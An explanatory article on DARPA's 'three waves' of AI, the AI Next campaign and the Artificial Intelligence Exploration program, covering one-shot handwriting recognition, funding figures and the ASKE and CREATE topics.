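# DARPA's "third wave" of AI and the Artificial Intelligence Exploration program

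## Launchbury's three waves of AI, 2015–2017

Officials at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, divided artificial intelligence into "three waves": handcrafted rules, statistical learning, and future systems that would adapt to their context and explain themselves. In 2018 the agency made the third wave the aim of a large campaign, AI Next, and of Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE), a fast way to fund small projects. DARPA dates from 1958, and one of its officials estimated in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* that it has funded AI research since about the early 1960s. It has no laboratories of its own and funds work at universities and companies, according to the National Press Foundation's *An Inside Look at the Agency Funding the Pentagon's Next-Generation Technology*.

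John Launchbury, who devised the three-wave scheme, is a computer scientist best known for his work on programming languages. He founded the software-assurance company Galois in 1999, joined DARPA in July 2014 and became director of its Information Innovation Office in September 2015. By his own account in Galois' *John Launchbury*, he began talking about three waves in 2015 to make sense of a burst of progress in machine learning and to put his office's research portfolio into context. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, adopted the language publicly. At the Atlantic Council on 2 May 2016, she spoke of a "second wave" of machines that learn, according to a summary in ExecutiveGov's *FedScoop*. She also called the technology powerful but "still quite fundamentally limited", as quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon research chief* (2016).

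Launchbury gives his fullest account of the three waves in a video talk. The talk was circulating by 22 February 2017, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted DARPA's notice of it as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Technica Curiosa published the same argument in prose under his name, also titled *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*.

### How the scheme grades each wave

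Launchbury treats intelligence as an ability to process information and grades each wave on four components of it. The table condenses his grades. The short definitions in its first column come from Prabhakar's slides, *Powerful But Limited*. She was scheduled to give a keynote of that title on 12 December 2016, according to the National Academies' meeting agenda, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

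| Ability | First wave: handcrafted knowledge | Second wave: statistical learning | Third wave: contextual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving rich, complex and subtle information | Poor | Very good | Perceives through a model of the world |
| Learning within an environment | None | Very good, given suitable data | Learns how the model should be structured |
| Abstracting to create new meanings | None | None to speak of | May begin to |
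| Reasoning to plan and decide | Very good on narrow problems | Minimal | Reasons and decides with the model |

These are an expert's judgments. Launchbury offers no test that would yield them, and the last column describes systems that nobody had built.

Launchbury's standard example of the first wave was tax software. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to the figures on a person's wage form. It reasons well, but it can take in little beyond the form and does not learn. Launchbury still considered such systems useful, citing DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, where systems built on first-wave techniques had recently found vulnerabilities in computer code.

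The weakness in perception was apparent in 2004, when DARPA invited teams to send driverless vehicles along some 150 miles of dirt track in California and Nevada (140 in Prabhakar's slides). None got further than eight miles. Prabhakar notes that the vehicles followed their satellite waypoints accurately but missed real obstacles or registered ones that did not exist. Launchbury's example is a dark shape ahead that might be a rock or only a shadow. A year later five vehicles completed the course, and both officials credit probabilistic methods that learned the terrain from sensor data. Teams also had another year to work on everything else, so the two races are weaker evidence for this explanation than a controlled comparison would be. The explanation still fits the 2004 failure, because it is very hard to write a rule in advance that separates every rock from every shadow.

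### What a neural network does, on this account

Launchbury uses geometry to explain why second-wave systems perceive well and reason badly. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Nearly all the points in that space look like static. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data gather on thin, curved sheets within the space, called manifolds. Each person's face has its own sheet, formed by photographs of it with the head at different angles and in different light. Recognizing faces means separating these sheets, which is difficult because they curl around one another.

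A neural network separates them by deforming the space. Launchbury's illustration uses two intertwined spiral arms on a flat page: stretch and squash the page in the right way and the arms come apart, so that a simple boundary can divide them. Each layer of the network performs one such deformation. In the usual notation, which he spares his audience, a layer turns its input $h$ into

$$h' = \sigma(Wh + b),$$

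where the matrix $W$ stretches and rotates the space, $b$ shifts it, and the function $\sigma$ bends it. After perhaps twenty layers the classes lie apart. He calls the whole apparatus "spreadsheets on steroids".

The numbers in $W$ and $b$ start out random, so the first answers are wrong. Training compares each answer with the desired one, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with other examples 50,000 or 100,000 times. Engineers still have to choose the design and prepare the data. Launchbury stresses that this takes a lot of work, contrary to the popular belief that the computer will simply learn things.

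### Where the second wave fails

Launchbury cites three incidents as evidence of AI's limits. In the first, an image-captioning system produced "A young boy is holding a baseball bat" for a picture that no person would describe that way. Prabhakar's slides, which credit Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei, show it beside a better caption about a construction worker in an orange vest. In the second, an engineer worked backwards through a vision system's calculations to design a faint distortion to add to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked unchanged to people, but the system labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. The third involved Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users bombarded it with offensive messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft withdrew it after 24 hours.

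Launchbury therefore concludes that second-wave systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Prabhakar making the same complaint in May 2016, that when such systems err, "they're wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". The caption and panda examples both directly support his conclusion, and the geometry suggests a reason for the panda error. Training sets the boundaries between the sheets, and someone who knows the calculations can look for a short step across a boundary in a direction in which real photographs never vary.

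Tay is a less fitting example of the second wave's flaws. It reflected its input very successfully, as Launchbury himself observes, and the problem was what people fed it. He concludes that skewed data produce bad adaptation in any system that keeps learning. But he also wanted third-wave systems to keep learning, so Tay is at least as much a warning about the third wave as evidence of what was wrong with the second.

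### What the third wave was supposed to be

Prabhakar's definition has three parts: engineers would create systems that construct explanatory models for classes of real-world phenomena, those systems would learn and reason as they met new tasks and situations, and machines and people would communicate naturally. Her colleague David Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, contain the same three clauses, which suggests that they were standard wording at the agency.

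Her list of third-wave technologies is looser than the definition. It consists of explainable AI, continuous learning, embedded machine learning, automatic whole-system causal models, and human-machine symbiosis. Causal models are explanatory almost by definition, and the slides include an early result of that kind, a web of influences that software had extracted from 1,000 research papers. Embedded machine learning ordinarily means running learned models on small devices. That is useful to a military agency, but it has no evident connection with explanation, and running a second-wave network on a small chip doesn't make it third-wave.

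Launchbury uses a picture of a cat as an example. A second-wave classifier labels it "cat" because that label had the highest calculated probability. He would prefer an explanation that cites the animal's ears, paws and fur. The March 2017 blog post *DARPA three waves of AI* argues that people cannot meet this standard either. People who recognize a cat cannot report what their visual cortex did. They mention fur and shape, which is far from a description of the neural process behind the judgment, and a machine's explanation of the same kind might also be constructed after the fact.

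This is a good objection to any system that classifies by one process and explains by another. It is much weaker against a system that uses the explanation itself to classify, as in Launchbury's other example.

### The handwriting example

To train a second-wave system to read handwriting takes 50,000 to 100,000 examples, Launchbury says. He would soon get bored if he had to show his own child how to write something that many times, and people may need only one or two examples. His alternative is to give the machine a model of how a hand moves in forming each character. Faced with a new image, the system asks how well its model of a four would account for it, then its model of a nine, and so on. In symbols, it chooses the character

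$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} P(\text{image} \mid c),$$

which is the most probable character if all are equally likely beforehand. Many different pen movements $s$ could produce a given character, so the quantity to compute is

$$P(\text{image} \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(\text{image} \mid s)\,P(s \mid c).$$

Suppose the image shows a closed loop with a tail. Someone writing a nine draws a loop and then a downstroke, and ordinary wobble accounts for any remaining differences. Someone writing a four would have to bend two straight strokes into a curve, which people seldom do, so $P(\text{image} \mid 4)$ is tiny. The system needs few examples because it already has a model of slant, wobble and ink that applies to every character. A new example only has to show which strokes its character uses. The system uses those strokes both to reach its answer and to explain it.

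Launchbury names no source for the example. The published work it most resembles is by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, which appeared in *Science* in December 2015. They collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, a dataset called Omniglot, with recordings of the pen strokes as well as the finished images. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program fixes the number of strokes, assembles each from a library of short pen movements, and specifies where each stroke begins relative to the others. Running it adds the irregularity of a real hand and puts ink on a grid of pixels. For a program $\psi$, one drawing $\theta$ and its image $I$,

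$$P(\psi, \theta, I) = P(\psi)\,P(\theta \mid \psi)\,P(I \mid \theta).$$

To compare two images, BPL searches for the programs that best account for the first, refits them to the second, and computes $\log P(I_2 \mid I_1)$. BPL infers its model of a character from a single image, which goes a step beyond Launchbury's version, where the system already has a model of each character.

In the test, a system sees one unfamiliar character and must pick its match from 20 characters of the same alphabet, so guessing fails 95% of the time. Each system first trains on a separate "background" set of either 30 alphabets or five. The table gives error rates from Lake and colleagues, their later review *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), and *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021). Paired figures are for two different sets of five alphabets.

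| System | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | – |
| BPL, 2015 | 3.3% | 4.3%, 4.0% |
| Convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 24.0%, 22.3% |
| Prototypical network, retested 2019 | 13.7% | 30.8%, 29.3% |
| Polis and Ilin's network, 2021 | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same, with rotated copies as extra characters | 1.75% | 4.9% |

The human error rate probably makes the machines look a little too good by comparison, since the volunteers answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. The best network of 2015, trained with additional altered images, had an error rate of 8.0%. When Lake and colleagues disabled BPL's ability to build characters out of parts, its error rate rose to 14.0%, about the same as the plain convolutional network's. This is fairly direct evidence that BPL's low error rate came from the model's structure.

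Launchbury's contrast between 100,000 examples and one or two needs adjusting, because the larger figure is for training a whole recognizer and the smaller one appears to be for adding a character. BPL was also trained on about 19,000 drawings (20 of each of 964 background characters), with pen recordings that the networks did not get. The five-alphabet results are therefore more informative, and in 2015 they heavily favored BPL.

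Neural networks have since caught up on much of this. Lake and colleagues complained in 2019 that many of the low error rates reported in the meantime came from an easier test, in which the choices were drawn from different alphabets. On the original test, Polis and Ilin beat both people and BPL with a network that compares two images part by part. It made no errors when it could match all 20 test images jointly, given that each was a different character. When trained on five alphabets with no added data, it still made far more errors than BPL. Adding rotated copies of the training images closed most of that gap, and joint matching then reduced errors to 1.5%, though BPL had neither aid.

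Classification was also only one of the original tasks. BPL could draw new examples of a character so well that judges could tell them from human drawings only 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning* (Zou and Kurtz, 2024) reports that deep learning was close to optimal on one-shot classification by then, but that few systems could both classify and draw. The example still shows that an explanatory model needs less data and serves several purposes, but after about six years it no longer served as proof that statistical learning could not learn a character from one image.

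### History, taxonomy or a case for funding

The scheme soon spread beyond DARPA. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (October 2016) began its account of the state of AI with three technology waves. The first was rule-based expert systems in the 1980s, and the second was machine learning from the 2000s onward. The Council judged the field to be in the early stages of "a possible third wave", and its description of what engineers might then create matches Prabhakar's three clauses almost word for word. Launchbury was a member of the task force behind the plan, so the match is more a sign that the idea had spread within government than evidence of independent agreement.

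The scheme is rough as history. Conscious Entities' *Third Wave AI?* (2018) says that the first wave "smooshes together" some very different approaches. The dates are also awkward, since Prabhakar's own chart of past DARPA programs includes one on artificial neural nets in 1991, well before the second wave supposedly began, and she describes the first wave as "still advancing". She lists the Go-playing program AlphaGo under the second wave, but according to a footnote in the national plan, it combines deep learning with a search method from the 1980s.

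In September 2016 a more sympathetic reader, a co-founder of the continual-learning start-up Cogitai, treated the scheme as a taxonomy. He wrote that he had heard Launchbury present it and was somewhat surprised to find it reasonably close to his own view. The response is unsigned, but he was probably Satinder Singh Baveja. Sony (2016), announcing an investment in Cogitai, names the founders as Mark Ring, Peter Stone and Baveja, and the response appeared on a blog where Baveja had written most of the early posts, such as *On Academic Freedom* (2008).

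His version divides the waves differently. He counts a system as handcrafted if experts wrote down much of its knowledge, even as probabilities, whereas Launchbury treats probabilistic methods as the defining feature of the second wave. His third wave consists of "continual learning" systems, which keep acquiring skills, often from a single example, and partly set their own goals. It does not include explanation, which is central for DARPA. He conceded that the boundaries were perhaps not sharp, that plenty of work crossed them, and that the third wave's name was not settled. He also disclosed his stake in a company devoted to continual learning.

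BPL shows that the waves overlap. It is a hybrid of the first two, because people built the idea of pen strokes into it by hand and it learned the statistics of strokes from data. This is consistent with Launchbury's talk, which ends by saying that the two need to come together. But it means that the third wave is a set of goals, which a system may meet with any mixture of methods, while the first two are kinds of method.

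That asymmetry makes most sense if the scheme is a case for funding. Launchbury has said that he wanted to put a research portfolio into context, and the grades do this by showing which abilities the second wave lacked. Industry was already exploiting that wave in what Prabhakar called "big markets" in her slides, which left the missing abilities for a public agency to fund. The national plan likewise gives priority to research that companies were unlikely to pay for. This does not make the diagnosis wrong, since the captions and the panda were real failures and the networks of 2015 needed far more data than people do. The third column of the table had much less evidence behind it, as Launchbury offered only two illustrations of a third-wave system, and one of them, the cat, was imaginary.

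## How DARPA pitched AI Next and AIE, 2018–2019

DARPA made the third wave a formal funding aim on 20 July 2018, when it announced Artificial Intelligence Exploration. In its *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), the agency asked researchers to explore what third-wave science and technology "could be". It described the third wave only as work that addresses the limitations of the first two. The press release, *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), added that machines should "contextually adapt to changing situations". The eventual goal was machines that serve as "trusted and collaborative partners" in national security.

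John Everett, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, describes such a partner in AFCEA's *DARPA to Increase Artificial Intelligence IQ*. In his example, a commander in the Arctic is planning missions with his officers. They would switch off a voice assistant that interrupted with the time and temperature. A partner would wait for a suitable moment, point out that it has been below freezing for 27 days, and suggest using the frozen river nearby as a road. This requires knowing something about ice, understanding the officers' goals, and noticing that nobody has mentioned the river.

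### How an AIE award worked

DARPA published each topic as an "AIE Opportunity", left it open for at least 30 days, and aimed to make awards within 90 days of posting it. Every proposal had to cover two phases. Phase 1 was a feasibility study of roughly three to nine months. Phase 2 was an optional proof of concept lasting nine to 15 months, which DARPA could take up at the outset or after seeing the first results. The agency expected the whole project to last no more than 18 months. Its total value, including any costs the researchers covered themselves, could not exceed $1 million. DARPA paid a fixed amount for each agreed milestone the researchers completed.

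The awards were "Other Transactions", agreements that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. This saved time because the regulation would have required a 45-day window for proposals. It also freed researchers from federal cost-accounting standards and let them negotiate individual clauses. Congress attached conditions to these agreements, and one way to qualify was to give a significant role to a nonprofit research institution or a company that did little conventional defense contracting. The agreements were legally for "prototypes", but DARPA counted a proof of concept as a prototype.

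DARPA modeled AIE on Disruptioneering, a process its Defense Sciences Office introduced in August 2017. According to DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2017), the office often needed six months or more after receiving a proposal to sign a contract and start work. That is a long wait for program managers, who have only three to five years to pursue their ideas. Disruptioneering limited the technical part of a proposal to eight pages and a whole program to $5 million. The process was not specific to AI. One of its first two programs concerned mechanical design, and the other concerned imaging through walls and other barriers. The office still uses the process and now allows itself 120 days to make an award, according to DARPA's *Disruptioneering acquisition technique to make awards in fewer than 120 days*.

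AIE made awards as quickly as DARPA had promised. Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, reported the early figures to a Senate subcommittee on 12 March 2019 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense*, 2021). DARPA had made 48 awards on six topics, worth $45 million in total, in an average of less than 90 days, compared with the usual six to nine months. The average award was about $940,000, so close to the limit that the total presumably includes the optional second phases. The average topic cost $7.5 million, more than an entire Disruptioneering program was supposed to cost.

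### The case for small trials

"We don't know what the third wave is going to look like yet," Highnam told reporters in 2019, in a National Defense Magazine article reposted by Asymmetric Dialogue as *DARPA’s ‘AI Next’ Program Bearing Fruit* (2019). DARPA's ordinary programs require major proposals and several years of work, a large commitment to an idea that may not be feasible. In slides from October 2018, Highnam (2018) presents AIE as a pool of money for short studies that would "quantify risks" and thereby help new programs start sooner. Valerie Browning, director of the Defense Sciences Office, said in Defense One's *Inside the Pentagon's Plan to Make Computers ‘Collaborative Partners’* (2018) that the most promising projects could grow into full programs.

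Invented figures show why this is attractive. Suppose a full program costs $40 million and one idea in ten is sound. Funding all ten costs $400 million for one success. Testing all ten at $1 million each and funding only the sound one costs $50 million. If three of the nine bad ideas also pass, the total rises to $170 million, still less than half the cost of funding all ten. Testing can therefore save money even with a good deal of error, but the saving depends on how well the trials separate good ideas from bad.

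DARPA had other reasons for making small, quick awards. Everett worried about a "GPU trap," in which graphics processors made it so easy to train neural networks that researchers who needed publications had little reason to try anything else. The awards could fund alternatives. Highnam also hoped to attract new people, since a graduate student could help write a proposal and do the research within a one- or two-year degree.

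### What 18 months and $1 million could settle

Some third-wave claims suit a small trial. To test whether a system learns from a handful of examples, a team can compare error rates on a fixed dataset, as Lake and colleagues did with handwritten characters. It can run an experiment with volunteers to test whether explanations help people predict a system's mistakes. It could even build a limited version of the Arctic assistant, give it facts about ice and vehicles, and see whether it proposes the river.

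Success there would not show that the assistant could make useful suggestions in situations its designers had never considered. Everett and Browning estimate that a 21-year-old may know between one million and ten million facts. A robot that scrambles eggs has to know that butter or cooking spray stops them from sticking, and that a can of the spray may explode on a hot burner. A method that works with a few hundred chosen facts may fail with a few million, and finding out takes much more than a feasibility study.

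Trust is harder still to establish. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent use, the chance of $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester who sees no failures needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 flawless trials. A simulator can run that many, but the result then holds only for conditions like the simulated ones, and third-wave systems were supposed to cope with conditions nobody had anticipated.

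A failed small trial is also hard to interpret. Highnam told the senators that researchers began developing the theory of machine learning in the mid-1970s, but that the field took off only in the last 10 to 15 years, once there was enough computing power and data. An 18-month project on neural networks in 1980 would probably have had discouraging results. AIE was therefore better suited to finding promising ideas than to ruling any out. Its short deadline also favored methods that yield results quickly, the same complaint Everett made about GPUs.

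The selection rules also encouraged caution. DARPA wanted "very high-risk, high-reward topics", yet its most important criterion was that an approach be "innovative, feasible, achievable, and complete", with an outcome that met the goal. Fixed payments further encourage caution if researchers must get a good result to be paid, but much less if they only have to finish an experiment.

To be eligible, work had to "provide insights into possible technical elements of third wave AI technologies", but this was not one of the three ranked criteria, which were scientific merit, relevance to DARPA's mission, and price. Since the announcement described the third wave by the shortcomings of the first two, a study of almost any weakness in machine learning could plausibly meet the eligibility requirement.

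### What the $2 billion covered

DARPA's director, Steven Walker, announced AI Next on 7 September 2018, at a symposium for the agency's sixtieth anniversary. DARPA's announcement (2018) described an investment of more than $2 billion over several years "in new and existing programs", with AIE as a key component. Walker called it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that would comprise all of the agency's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*.

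The headline figure was roughly DARPA's whole AI budget for five years. Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army & Team Platypus* (2018) reported that AI spending would rise by 25% in 2019, to $400 million, and that an additional $100 million would go to the third wave. These figures do not quite agree, because a 25% rise to $400 million is an increase of only $80 million. By either figure, DARPA had been spending $300 million to $320 million a year. Five more years at that rate would have cost at least $1.5 billion, so the increase was worth perhaps $400 million to $500 million over the five years.

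In his prepared testimony in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) divided the campaign into three thrusts: strengthening the foundations of second-wave AI, using it more widely, and creating third-wave AI. He also listed five technical areas, which DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes in nearly the same words. The table matches each area with the thrust it fits best.

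| Area | What DARPA planned | Closest thrust |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Automate Defense Department business processes; use AI in cyber defense, prosthetic limbs and other projects | Wider use of the second wave |
| Robust AI | Study how AI systems fail, so that the military can rely on them | Firmer foundations |
| Adversarial AI | Protect systems from deceptive inputs, corrupted training data and cyber attack | Firmer foundations |
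| High-performance AI | Build faster hardware that uses less power; reduce the need for labelled data | Mostly firmer foundations |
| Next-generation AI | Create systems that explain their actions and reason with common sense | Creation of the third wave |

The campaign's plans for business processes went well outside the third wave. DARPA wanted to vet people for security clearances in a week and accredit software for use in a day. These were worthwhile aims for a large bureaucracy, but Highnam said that automating accreditation already appeared possible with "known AI and other technologies".

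He also said that more than 24 programs were "pushing beyond second wave machine learning towards contextual reasoning capabilities" and that more than 55 others were using AI in some way. By those figures, about 30% of DARPA's AI programs were third-wave work. The figures in the September announcement were more than 20 and more than 60, which put the share at about 25%.

Highnam's prepared examples of current programs fit the description. Lifelong Learning Machines aimed to develop systems that keep learning without losing what they already know, and Explainable AI aimed to develop systems that could explain their decisions. Machine Common Sense, launched in October 2018, had two strands. In the first, researchers would build models that learn about objects, places and other agents as infants do, and compare the models' performance with milestones from developmental psychology. In the second,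 they would build a store of common-sense knowledge from the web and test it on questions from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

The 30% may still be too high. Highnam did not list all 24 programs, and some may have been closer to the second wave. Assured Autonomy, for instance, sought ways to guarantee that vehicles and other machines with learned components behave safely. It advanced the state of the art, but its purpose was to make second-wave technology dependable. A count of programs also does not reflect their size, and Highnam gave no budget for each thrust.

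By DARPA's account, the third wave was the purpose of one thrust in three and of roughly a quarter to a third of the programs. This is hard to reconcile with Highnam's statement that DARPA was "focusing its investments" on the third wave, unless he meant new money, which would fit what Walker told reporters about the additional $100 million. AIE was the part of the campaign most explicitly devoted to the third wave, and its first $45 million was just over 2% of the $2 billion.

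DARPA had good reasons to spend so much on the second wave. Besides the altered panda photograph, Highnam showed the senators a stop sign that a machine misclassified as a speed-limit sign after someone put a small sticker on it. DARPA expects soldiers to depend on such systems, so it has to deal with those failures whatever comes next. But the name "AI Next" was misleading, because the budget went largely to improving and applying AI that already existed.

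### From "adaptation" to "explain"

In October 2018 Highnam changed Prabhakar's label for the third wave from "contextual adaptation" to "contextual reasoning". He also gave each wave a verb: "describe" for the first, "recognize" for the second and "explain" for the third.

The idea changed little. The AI Next announcement used the terms "contextual adaptation" and "contextual reasoning", and Highnam testified that third-wave research would allow machines to "adapt contextually to changing situations". His slides proposed research on the motives of other actors, on cause and effect in everyday physics, and on knowledge of the world. Like Prabhakar's definition, all of these require a model of how something works. The three waves also became a way of presenting DARPA's past. Interactive AI Magazine (2020) introduced a special issue whose main articles cover them, and the contents page of AI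 Magazine's *Vol. 41 No. 2* (2020) lists a three-page piece by Highnam on DARPA's AI "vision".

The emphasis did change, from the machine's abilities to the person relying on it. Highnam told the senators that systems must explain themselves before people will trust them in difficult, stressful situations. Fox News quotes him making the same point about combat, where people "have to trust it when the computer gives them an answer".

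"Explain" is a poorer test of whether a system belongs to the third wave than "contextual adaptation", though it is easier to remember. Tax software, the standard first-wave example, can list every rule it applied. Highnam's slides illustrate explainable AI with the sentence "This is a Russian tank, it has a rounded front fender." A program could attach that sentence to a second-wave label without any model of what a tank is or does. The new slogan left out adapting to unforeseen situations, which is a much harder requirement.

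## How well AIE topics matched the vision, 2018–2025

DARPA had launched nearly 30 AIE topics by December 2021, according to its *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021). Prabhakar's definition of the third wave and the goal of "trusted" partners suggest four tests for these topics: whether DARPA asked researchers for explanatory models, adaptation to new tasks, explanation or natural communication with people, and grounds for people to trust the result.

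The verdicts below come from comparing seven selected AIE topics with those tests. They are not DARPA's, and no outside body appears to have evaluated the topics this way. Seven topics are too few to establish what share of AIE was third-wave work. A call for proposals is also evidence only of what DARPA wanted, which may differ considerably from what it got.

### ASKE: recovering scientific models

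DARPA's first topic, in August 2018, was the best match of the seven. According to DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)*, computational models can predict and explain complex systems, but experts build them slowly by hand, and few scientists are also expert programmers. Many of a model's assumptions are also hidden in its code.

DARPA divided the work into two parts. In "machine-assisted curation", a system would read a model's code, documentation and related papers, extract the equations and causal relations, and keep them up to date. It would also compare independent models of the same subject and generate working code from an edited model. DARPA's example was models of plant growth, which needed new equations once researchers found that ozone damage mattered. In "machine-assisted inference", a system would turn an expert's question into runs of a model. The expert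 could ask for a prediction, a comparison of two strategies, or an estimate of what would have happened if some quantity had been different.

An invented epidemic illustrates how the parts fit together. A curation system reads several papers and an old simulation program. It works out that a variable named `b` in the code is what the papers call the transmission rate, and it recovers the equations

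$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I.$$

Here $S$ people out of a population of $N$ can still catch the disease, and $I$ people have it. The transmission rate $\beta$ is 0.3 per day and the recovery rate $\gamma$ is 0.1 per day, so an infection lasts ten days on average. The system also records assumptions the programmers may never have written down, for example that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that people who recover are immune.

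A health official then asks what happens if transmission halves. The inference system sets $\beta$ to 0.15 and runs the model again. The reproduction number, $\beta/\gamma$, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. It falls from 3 to 1.5, which is still above 1, so the epidemic keeps growing, but early cases double about every 14 days instead of every 3.5. The share of people ever infected falls from about 94% to about 58%. The system can justify its answer by citing the equations and the paper that supplied the recovery rate. A program that had only fitted a curve to past case counts could not model this change, because it would have no transmission rate to adjust.

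At least one project was close to the third-wave vision. The project page *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* describes software that would read epidemiology papers and their code, extract parameters and causal relationships, and link them in a graph it could use to build new models.

ASKE clearly passes the tests for explanatory models and for explanation, since DARPA required human-readable explanations in both parts. It also does well on trust, because researchers had to address uncertainty in their models, compare their systems with the best alternatives, and report accuracy and robustness. Adaptation is a weaker match, because each team chose its scientific field and reference models in advance. ASKE also falls short of Prabhakar's definition, in which the machine constructs the explanatory model. In ASKE, scientists had already done most of the explaining, and the machine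 mainly had to recover their explanations from their code. DARPA hoped that the systems would "eventually" generate and test their own hypotheses.

The results were encouraging. Joshua Elliott, who managed ASKE, said that its tools extended an existing epidemic model 50 times faster than the best manual methods. With the same tools, researchers could create a new model in a different field eight times faster than with current procedures. DARPA doesn't explain how the teams timed the work, and the two figures are for different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show whether the tools work less well in a new field. Both figures measure speed, not how often the tools misread a paper or missed an assumption.

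COVID-19 was an unplanned test of the teams' tools. Galois, the company Launchbury had founded, worked with officials to adapt national epidemic models to local conditions, so that planners could see which model best estimated demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators. Researchers at Harvard Medical School used ASKE tools to list candidate drugs for laboratory experiments, and early results were positive for vitamin D and a compound called MDL-28170. The planning work is the better evidence for the third-wave idea because it required taking models apart and refitting them to places they weren't designed for, although people did much of the refitting.

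In December 2021 DARPA announced a larger program, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM), which it credited to ASKE's success. AIE projects were supposed to lead to larger programs in this way. According to DARPA's *ASKEM*, the new program would let experts trace a model back to its sources and assumptions, with epidemics and space weather as its main uses.

### CREATE: machine teams without a controller

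A year after ASKE, DARPA addressed adaptation directly with Context Reasoning for Autonomous Teaming (CREATE), issuing the call on 3 September 2019. The program covered teams of small drones, undersea vehicles, ground sensors and satellites, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *CREATE research project seeks technologies for teaming artificial intelligence (AI) autonomous machines* (2019). Defense One's *DARPA to add reasoning to autonomous teams* (2019) explains that such teams still needed a person to direct them and to make decisions when circumstances changed. That arrangement fails when communications are lost. DARPA wanted teams that could take on several unplanned missions at once without central control.

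Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches CREATE program* (2019) reproduces the technical argument. DARPA complained that existing methods relied on fixed objectives, fixed swarm behaviors "or other Markov Decision Processes". A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard mathematical description of making decisions step by step. A designer specifies the possible states $s$ of the world, the available actions $a$, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The machine then looks for the policy $\pi$, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward:

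$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The designer settles all of this before the mission, which is a problem when something unexpected happens. Suppose a team of drones has a policy for photographing a road, and a bridge on the road collapses. The reward includes nothing for finding stranded drivers, so the policy gives them no priority. The list of states may not even include one in which the bridge is down. The number of states is also a problem. Ten drones that can each be in 100 places have $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, joint positions, far too many to consider one by one.

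DARPA proposed "context reasoning" as the remedy. Each machine would use stored facts, relationships and models to form hypotheses about what it observed and what its orders meant. *CREATE* lists three sources for this knowledge: general facts about places and things, procedures from manuals and playbooks, and the machines' own experience. Each machine would then decide for itself. DARPA conceded that local decisions are "less informed and suboptimal" but considered them fast, suitable for mixed teams and "infinitely scalable".

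The case against MDPs is somewhat overstated. A designer can make the current mission part of the state, so that one policy covers many missions, and a machine that inferred a new goal from context could still use an MDP to plan for it. But a designer can't list missions that nobody has anticipated, and those were the ones DARPA cared about.

Its approach to safety had a more serious problem. In the call, quoted in C4ISRNET's *Can DARPA create an AI for unmanned unmanned teaming* (2019), DARPA observed that fully autonomous machines may take "undesirable action" and that commanders were unlikely to foresee every safeguard they would need. It therefore wanted teams to limit the cost of such actions, which it called "regret". C4ISRNET points out that regret is a standard term in reinforcement learning, where it usually means how far a system's reward fell short of the best it could have earned.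 Limiting regret requires a measure of cost, but DARPA also wanted to remove "the need for pre-planned cost function definition". A machine could meet both demands only by inferring the right costs from context, so any guarantee would depend on how accurate those inferences were.

Of the seven topics, CREATE matches the vision most closely on adaptation, and DARPA at least took trust seriously. It only partly matches the vision on explanatory models, because machines were meant to reason with stored models but did not have to build them. It includes little about explanation to people, because most of the communication would be between machines.

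Public results are scarce. Herd's *Perlis Leads Team that Wins $1M DARPA Award for AI Research* reports that the University of Maryland received $980,000 over 18 months for a project led by the computer scientist Don Perlis. DARPA lists CREATE as complete but gives no findings. Even full success would have settled little, since the proof of concept only had to refine the techniques and show that they could run on at least one small machine.

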